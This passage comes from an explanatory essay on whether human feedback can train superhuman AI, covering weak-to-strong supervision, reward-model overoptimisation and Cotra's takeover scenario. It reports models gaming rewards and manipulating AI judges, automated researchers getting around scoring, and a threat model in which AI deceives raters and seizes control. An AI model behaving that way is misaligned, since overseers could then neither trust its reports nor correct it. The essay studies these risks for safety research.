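Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment from the table's second row with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They had enough computing power to rerun only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they question how often it happens when developers train on hired annotators' judgements.

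The figures in the table therefore shouldn't serve as estimates for ordinary RLHF. But the flawed setup partly resembles the situation that worries people about superintelligence, because a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a person judging a proof she can't follow. A superhuman model, however, would have the information its judge lacked, so it could give either a correct answer or a persuasive one. Neither study tested a well-informed policy with a poorly informed judge. Wen and colleagues withheld the passage from both, and the corrected experiment gave it to both.

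### Learning more than the judges know

Optimists about human feedback have a different reply to the ceiling argument. A capable model may already understand a task so well that flawed judgements are enough to show it which task people mean. It could then do the task properly instead of copying the judges' mistakes. Similarly, a pupil who is good at arithmetic might still give correct answers when the marking scheme contains a few wrong ones.

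Burns and colleagues tested this by using small models as stand-ins for human judges. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

share recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

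If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap.

The large models almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language-classification tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, GPT-4, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to strengthen the large model's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, models recovered over 40% of the gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small.

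The results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. The large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task. Stopping training at the best moment helped, as did extra next-token training on the conversations, and the two together raised recovery to 30–40%. But choosing the best moment required the correct labels, so this was not a usable method.

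In his 2024 talk, Leike, a co-author of the study, took the 10% result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale. He said that if people become weak supervisors, the models they train may perform far below their real ability, though he called this reasoning by analogy because people differ from small models. The figure also calls for caution because the correct labels in this task were human preferences. A model that recovered the whole gap would have become very good at predicting those preferences, but the experiment didn't measure whether a model could learn to judge answers better than people do.

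Burns and colleagues say their results could be too optimistic, partly because the large models had probably seen human-level work on many of these tasks during pretraining, whereas nobody has written superhuman work for a future model to read. An experiment with image classifiers partly addresses this concern. The students had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a category name, yet they recovered 42% and 58% of the gap when a weaker classifier labelled the pictures for them.

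The other problem is imitation. A language model trained on human writing is likely to be very good at predicting human mistakes, and a reward model is trained to predict human verdicts. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing. Burns and colleagues' largest models were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' errors, which helped them. When the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into each prompt, the average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

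More recent work has recovered much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers for five more days at a cost of about $18,000, found a method that recovered 97%.

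Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that this method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results in coding. When the team tried one of the new methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

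The 97% also depended on scores calculated from the correct labels, which nobody could provide for superhuman work. The automated researchers didn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and discard every method that failed. Some of them also found ways around the problem, for example by running code to see whether it worked, and the team disqualified those entries. The result shows that imperfect labels can contain enough information to train a much stronger model in at least one setting, but not how people would find the right method without the correct labels.

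All these experiments trained models to classify or choose among existing answers. Burns and colleagues describe the aim as bringing out knowledge the strong model already has, so success wouldn't by itself add knowledge. It could still raise the limit on what RLHF can achieve, because a reward model more accurate than its raters could reward strategies they undervalue. The policy would then have to find those strategies, and the reward model would have to stay accurate while the policy trained against it, but none of these experiments included policy training.

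### From easy problems to hard ones

People could also avoid most of their mistakes by judging only work they understand, and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder work. A mathematician might reward correct proofs of undergraduate theorems and never rate an attempt at an open problem. Her judgements would be reliable, but they would cover only problems easier than the ones she cares about.

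Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well human players do on them. They trained models on the correct moves for easy puzzles, those rated below a cutoff that they varied from 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

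The distance mattered in other studies too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training helped significantly less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging, but it tested shorter jumps, such as from three-step plans to five-step plans. Every training method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder problems, and reinforcement learning with GRPO helped most.

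In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five levels of problems solved 97.5% of new problems at that level but only 32.5% at the hardest. The paper attributes the drop to the model learning shallow rules of thumb. Any model would do somewhat worse on harder problems, so the drop is weaker evidence for this than another result, in which models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level, including the easiest. If the same holds for human feedback, the judgements people find hardest to make are the most valuable for training.

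If supervision works only across small gaps in capability, people could supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model could supervise a slightly better one, and so on. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives this plan some support, since its method produced larger gains when the supervisor and the student were closer in size. When Burns and colleagues tried the plan in chess, putting two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest clearly improved the result. The approach helped only a little on language tasks and didn't help at all in predicting ChatGPT preferences.

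In a chain like this, people supervise only the first model and each model supervises the next, so any systematic mistake the first model learns from people can pass to later models. Even on the broad reading, training the later models would count as human feedback only if people still decided the rewards and used the earlier models as advisers.

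## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward?

A policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model usually improves for a while and then gets worse, although its reward score keeps rising. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem, called overoptimisation, at ByteDance. It can happen even if human judges label every example correctly, because the reward model learns from a limited set of labels and must extrapolate to everything else.

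A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training comparisons. The policy starts near those outputs, then moves away towards whatever scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both equally. So, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will reach, and accuracy on existing labels doesn't guarantee this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If apologies are rare in the test comparisons, a flaw like that barely lowers measured accuracy, but a policy can still raise its scores by apologising in every answer.

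### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking this effect with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

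Two simple formulas fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and count gold reward from the starting policy's average:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast true quality improves at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinitely steep slope.

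Both curves have a peak, which is where the slope is zero:

1. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd. It is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b).
2. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × exp(a/b − 1).

The table uses invented values, with a = 1 throughout, to show how sensitive the peaks are to b.

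| b | Best-of-n: KL at peak | Best-of-n: gold reward at peak | Reinforcement learning: KL at peak | Reinforcement learning: gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 403 | 5.0 |

In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of the coefficient a fitted every size of reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while b fell almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Larger reward models therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before performance peaked, and the peak was higher. If the linear trend continued, b would eventually reach zero and overoptimisation would disappear, but nobody has shown that it continues beyond the thousandfold range that Gao and colleagues tested.

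With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though a and b followed no clear pattern. Training the proxy on the same comparisons four times didn't help. The bound that Aouad and colleagues proved also implies that the KL divergence to optimise to should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. By that rule, the divergence should be about 12 for 100,000 comparisons and only about 16 for ten million. These figures don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

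A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable policy might have exploited the reward model sooner. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

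Methods that don't train a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

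### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that answers scoring s points above average then have an average true quality above the mean of:

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, only half of each point gained in the learned reward is real improvement, but quality still never falls.

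Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps.

The effect can be uneven for a single question, as with one riddle from their experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was a sponge. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge. The gold model's scores count as the truth only because the experiments define them that way.

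### When the KL penalty fails

Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that optimising against a learned reward can fail much worse than this. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with stock market returns, whereas a bell curve is light-tailed.

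If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous average reward while hardly moving. Take all the outputs whose reward exceeds some huge threshold t, and raise their combined probability from q to c/t. Each is worth at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly:

(c/t) × log((c/t)/q)

Suppose q is 1/t³, c is 10 and t is a million. The policy then produces one of these rare outputs once in 100,000 answers, its average reward rises by at least 10, and the divergence is about 0.0003. A larger t makes the divergence even smaller. With a bell curve, q shrinks so fast that the same gain in reward requires more divergence as t grows.

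If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point can't be noticeably more useful on average, so the reward can grow without limit while average utility barely changes.

The theorem has a more hopeful counterpart. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the ideal policy's utility rise without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large, unbiased errors about middling ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects middling answers whose scores are too high by chance.

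The theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that training will find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for strings that the larger model overrated, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13, and it would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that the decline that Gao and colleagues found came from errors that depend on quality, though they couldn't search every string. Either way, they conclude, the KL penalty can't be the whole reason why RLHF works with flawed rewards.

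### Fresh labels

If the reward model goes wrong on outputs it hasn't seen, developers can collect labels on those outputs and retrain it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for every round, and assume that a and b stay the same and that distances add up. The total is then:

gold reward = d(a − b log d + b log k)

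This is k copies of the one-round curve laid end to end. The peak is k times as far away and k times as high, so ten rounds would bring ten times the gain of one, and the gain would grow without limit as rounds were added.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters, labelling answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models trained on those labels had 70 or 160 million. After one round, policies with a divergence of more than about 200 from the initial policy collapsed to negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that diverged that far still had positive scores. But the gains mostly levelled off after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers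 tried.

The best method was to train each new reward model on all the labels collected so far and restart the policy from the supervised model every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because a policy that had overoptimised seldom recovered. This makes the experiment an imperfect test of the formula, which assumes that each round builds on the last. The models were also tiny. The plateau is evidence that gains don't simply add up, but it doesn't establish a general limit of three rounds.

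More frequent updates seem to help. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters that was updated, along with its reward model, after every 64 comparisons. The researchers chose which answers to compare by estimating how uncertain the reward model was. Earlier methods of this kind had collapsed partway through training, and adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented that. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 collected in advance. The researchers project that a million would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged all the comparisons and the final policies, so the result shows how quickly a policy can learn that model's preferences.

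### Several reward models instead of one

A weak spot that a policy exploits in one reward model may not exist in another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea by training several reward models and combining their scores. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, take the lowest score or subtract points when the models disagree. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the more cautious methods can reduce overoptimisation substantially, especially when the labels are noisy. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging added little with their smaller reward models, but both averaging and taking the lowest score did much better with the larger ones.

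*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of an ensemble's reward models are unbiased, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so four times as many models would halve it. In practice the models tend to share flaws, because they learn from similar data and often start from the same pretrained network. If half the variance of each model's error is shared by all of them, averaging 100 models reduces the typical error by only about 29%, and averaging a million reduces it hardly any further. Ensembles are more robust to optimisation when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained models have some failures in common.

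### Reward models that reason

A reward model can write out its reasoning before giving a score, which usually makes it more accurate on fixed tests. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such a model is also a better target for training, and their results look contradictory.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold model, which is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues had, and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason became badly overoptimised. Larger judges delayed this and raised the peak gold score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores kept climbing, then rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

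When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing the tasks and learned to write text that gets high marks from AI judges. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The gold model gave these answers high marks, so its scores alone would have made overoptimisation look solved. The marks stayed high even after the researchers rewrote the gold model's instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, also scored the policy highly, preferring its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

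*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the opposite ranking in creative writing. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered directly trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501. The policy trained by the direct judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The gold model also answers directly, which may favour judges that do the same, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

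Both studies found that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how a judge will perform in training. In Liu and colleagues' study, marking guidelines written by the gold model made one direct judge agree with that model slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but policies still overoptimised against the direct judge. Larger judges generally helped in both studies, and Raychev and colleagues saw benefits even from direct judges larger than the policy. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges did well on gold scores only if they had learned from the gold model's written reasoning, perhaps because they picked up its blind spots along with its standards.

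### Does iteration remove the limit?

Repeated labelling removes the fixed ceiling that a single reward model imposes, but it requires new labels for as long as the policy keeps moving. On Gao and colleagues' assumptions, moving the policy ten times as far takes ten rounds of labelling. That is affordable for work that people can judge in a few minutes, particularly if methods like Asghari and colleagues' reduce the number of labels needed.

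The assumption that a and b stay constant is harder to defend, because it requires the labels in round ten to be as informative as those in round one. Bai and colleagues, who used real crowdworkers, found that their reward model predicted people's choices less well as the answers improved. The newer experiments can't measure how far this decline goes, because they simulate raters with a gold model, whose labels are unaffected by fatigue and correct by definition.

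New labels also move the reward model only towards what the labeller believes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, another round of labels from the gold model would have marked the manipulative answers as excellent, and the next reward model would have been trained to reward them. Human raters would have caught that trick at once, since the answers plainly didn't do what the user had asked. They would be much less likely to catch a subtle flaw in a long proof, and more rounds of labels from raters who missed it wouldn't teach the reward model to penalise it.

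## What is the case that human feedback could be enough?

Raters' blind spots matter less if they can use outside evidence when they decide rewards. A rater who would miss a subtle flaw in a long proof can run it through a proof checker, and one who can't judge a business plan can wait to see whether the business makes money. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described how this kind of training might produce AI powerful enough to transform the world. She meant it as a warning, but it is also one of the most detailed accounts of how human feedback could be enough.

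### Human feedback on diverse tasks

Cotra imagines a company that wants one neural network to do any research or engineering job that a person can do at a computer. The network sees the screen and produces keystrokes. She calls the training method human feedback on diverse tasks, and it has three stages:

1. The network learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. It learns to imitate what a person would do next, perhaps from recordings of employees' screens and keyboards. After this it behaves roughly like someone using a computer, instead of pressing keys at random.
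3. It practises a wide range of hard tasks by reinforcement learning. People choose the tasks, the order and what earns a reward.

The plan deliberately uses only techniques that developers had already used to train leading models, including next-word prediction for GPT-3 and RLHF for models that follow instructions. Cotra argues that a team could start straight away if it had a large enough untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire a huge number of people. The team would need harder and more varied tasks than anyone had used before, but no fundamentally new method.

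Whether this would work depends on an assumption Cotra calls "HFDT scales far", after the method's initials. She assumes that larger models, trained this way on more and harder tasks, will eventually advance frontier science by themselves and then keep getting more powerful. Many copies of such a model could together radically speed up research, and could defeat humanity if they tried. A system that kept improving past this point would eventually meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

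Cotra calls the assumption plausible but says she won't defend it, because her post is about what would follow if it were true. She also lists ways it could fail. The model might need to be too large to afford, developers might be unable to create tasks that are hard and varied enough, or the training might run into technical difficulties.

Cotra explains why variety should produce general skill. A model that only has to predict text fairly well can rely on crude statistics, and one that predicts a single narrow kind of text, such as wedding announcements, can memorise. Neither approach works for a model that has to be very accurate on many kinds of text, so training pushes it towards principles that apply widely, such as how causes lead to effects. Cotra expects reinforcement learning on varied, difficult tasks to build on this. Later experiments partly support her. Models that practised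 short combinations of skills could often handle longer ones, but they rarely found a qualitatively new strategy.

Defenders of the assumption can also cite later experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems they had failed on every attempt before training, and new labels kept reward models useful for longer. People can also recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. None of these obviously stops working at human level. But nobody has shown that they work together on tasks whose results take years to appear, or where people disagree about what a good result is.

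### What the raters may consult

Cotra's raters can consider results as well as their own opinion when they judge the model's work. They might reward a program for running fast, passing a compiler's checks and having good style. They might reward business advice partly for sounding sensible and partly for what happened when somebody followed it. For a game, they might just use the score. Cotra compares them to a boss whose opinion of an employee depends heavily on sales figures. She says the feedback would not be exclusively human, but she calls it human feedback because human judgement remains central.

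A rater who adopts a game's score as the reward makes one decision, and the game can then supply millions of rewards. This weakens the argument that human choices contain too little information to teach a model much. But nearly all the information in those rewards comes from the game, so the example is weak evidence of how much people's own judgements can teach.

People can still discourage cheating that a program counting only points would reward. In one of Cotra's examples, the trainers give the model a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and they give a much lower reward for winning by cheating than for losing honestly.

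So Cotra's proposal supports the broad reading of "by itself" but not the narrow one. It goes beyond even the broad reading wherever people leave a task to an automatic score and never check it again.

### Is reward enough?

A more general argument for optimism is that almost any reward might suffice if it is hard enough to earn. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward. One of their examples was a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, handle them, remember where things go, predict messes from conversation and encourage young children to make less mess.

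Silver and Sutton later noted that the hypothesis can include rewards based on human feedback. They also sketched one of the most ambitious versions of the broad reading, a system in which a neural network calculates the reward from measurements. For someone who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the measurements. Her satisfaction is the overall objective, and the measurements provide frequent rewards along the way. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a lot of learning.

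The hypothesis gives less support to ordinary RLHF. The robot has to learn many skills because keeping a real kitchen clean is difficult, but a language model may need fewer skills to write something that a rater will approve of. Silver himself also appears to favor methods other than human feedback. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that his start-up aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

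Critics of the hypothesis have focused on how much people must supply besides the reward. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) points out that a robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the children. To prevent this, a person has to tell it in advance what it must not do, since it can't learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. Glukhov adds that learning what a spotless glass looks like by trial and error would take many attempts, with a person always there to judge them. Demonstrations would be quicker, but they put human intelligence into the training.

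This is a good objection to the idea that a bare reward is enough, but a weaker one to RLHF, which explicitly depends on human intelligence. The base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people consider clean and about not harming children. The example of the robot emptying the house also shows a failure to control the robot more than a lack of ability, because removing a family against its will would take considerable skill.

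Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward could produce learning and imitation, but they argue that other parts of intelligence require balancing several aims. Adding the scores for each aim with fixed weights can make good compromises impossible to select. Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced plan gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5, so the balanced plan never wins, even if everybody would choose it.

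RLHF can avoid this problem. Raters who see all three plans can prefer the balanced one, and a reward model can learn to give it the highest score, because a neural network doesn't have to score plans by adding up fixed weights. Other parts of the objection are harder to avoid. Vamplew and colleagues point out that one number can't represent some strict priorities, such as putting safety before any gain in speed. They also argue that an agent trained only on one combined reward will adapt slowly when people's priorities change, whereas an agent that tracks each aim separately can adjust almost at once.

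*Agent-centric learning* (2025) repeats an older worry that a cleaning robot might hide a mess instead of removing it. This worry applies directly to human feedback, because a person who only glanced around the kitchen would reward the robot for hiding the mess. The broad reading of human feedback allows her to open the cupboards and find it, but only if she thinks to look there.

### Building a successor

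On the indirect reading, human feedback would only have to produce a competent AI researcher, which is a much smaller task than producing superintelligence directly. Cotra's 2022 scenario includes this route. Many copies of her imagined model design better chips, make AI software more efficient and earn money to buy more hardware. Each improvement allows more copies to run or makes them more capable, and they then do further research. The later improvements wouldn't have to come from human feedback. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists larger models and datasets, new technical paradigms and better coordination between AI agents as other ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and automated researchers could work on all of them.

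By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents can take on hours of work and delegate some of it to other agents. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a good idea may need very few lines. Anthropic also says its systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people.

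METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

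In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to have this effect. She did it in steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their rate of improvement has to more than double for total progress to double. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast. If they provided half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.
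2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra therefore settles on a speed-up of roughly ten.

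Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If AI keeps improving and speeds them up further, progress could compound, and she says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The calculation is very sensitive to the first number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. With 1.4, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about three. Under Cotra's formula, a shortage of computing power could also slow things down, because a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output only tenfold. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic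 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Results on such tasks may not carry over to deciding what to research. Anthropic's project on weak supervision is a reason for caution, because the copies of Claude that beat human researchers on a numerical score didn't measurably improve a production model.

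RLHF alone almost certainly didn't produce these automated AI researchers. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that models' skills in coding and using tools had come increasingly from execution feedback, in which a model runs code and observes the result. Automated AI researchers depend heavily on both skills, and developers are very unlikely to have since given up a method that worked so well. If those rewards counted as human feedback because people chose them, so would nearly all modern training.

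The indirect argument is that human feedback could produce capable AI researchers, which could then speed up the development of their successors. The evidence from 2026 supports the second part of this argument, but it doesn't show the first.

### Capable but not under control

Cotra argues that if her training method scaled, AI would more likely than not take over from people. She also assumes that companies would race to build the most powerful models they could and take only basic safety precautions.

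Cotra argues that a model able to do frontier research would understand how people were training it and what mistakes its raters tended to make. Sometimes it would get more reward by misleading them than by being honest. She imagines the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes round the sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for saying it. Training would therefore favour a model that did whatever scored best, including deceiving people when it could get away with it. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

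The damage is limited while people keep close control. Once many copies of the AI are transforming science and industry, people can no longer follow the details, so they give rewards on crude grounds such as whether profits are rising. The copies could then get more reward by seizing control of the reward process. Even if they had developed other goals, they could pursue them better without people in charge. Punishing a failed attempt might only teach them to wait for a better opportunity.

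Feedback could be good enough to make a model capable but not to make it safe. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 training situations the best honest work gets a reward of 1, but in the other ten the raters mistakenly give honest work 0 and a clever deception 1. An honest model averages 0.99, while an equally skilled model that deceives people only in those ten situations averages 1. The rewards are accurate enough to teach either model almost everything it needs, but they slightly favour the deceptive one. If the raters correct all ten mistakes, and the second model behaves honestly whenever deception wouldn't increase its reward, both models average 1, so the rewards still don't favour the honest one.

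Cotra considers several simple remedies in the post's *Appendices*, on the blog Cold Takes. Better-informed raters would catch more lies, but the model could adapt to whatever the best available raters tended to miss. Requiring the model to prove its claims would work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are often decisive, but much less well in economics or policy, where intelligent people find bad arguments convincing.

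Cotra's conclusion depends on the kind of model that training would produce. She acknowledges that some researchers expect honesty to be simpler or more natural for a model to learn, though she finds their arguments unconvincing. But a reward of 1 instead of 0.99 is a small advantage, and no experiment has shown which kind of model would result at this level of ability.

Paul Christiano, whom Cotra names as the biggest influence on her views about alignment, was more hopeful in 2023. He was responding to people who thought training on human evaluations could never work, not to Cotra in particular. He agreed that simple versions might fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn against people too quickly for them to respond. But he said almost all the arguments for failure apply only beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He also thought the arguments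 about deception made it plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence in it rather than 50%, and that people might make fundamental improvements to RLHF in the meantime.

If Christiano is right, there could be a period in which human feedback still works on AI systems that are already good enough to do AI research. Researchers could use those systems to find better ways of supervising the next ones. But faster research would also bring more capable systems sooner, which would shorten the period.

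Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This fits Christiano's view well, but it fits Cotra's too, because she expects a takeover attempt only once it is likely to succeed.

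Capability and control are harder to separate on the indirect route. A model that gets approval by making failed experiments look successful won't build a better successor, so people need enough control to get honest research out of it. Checking whether the successor performs better would expose some of the faked results, but it would help much less with a research programme that might take ten years to succeed.

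## What do rewards from measured results add?

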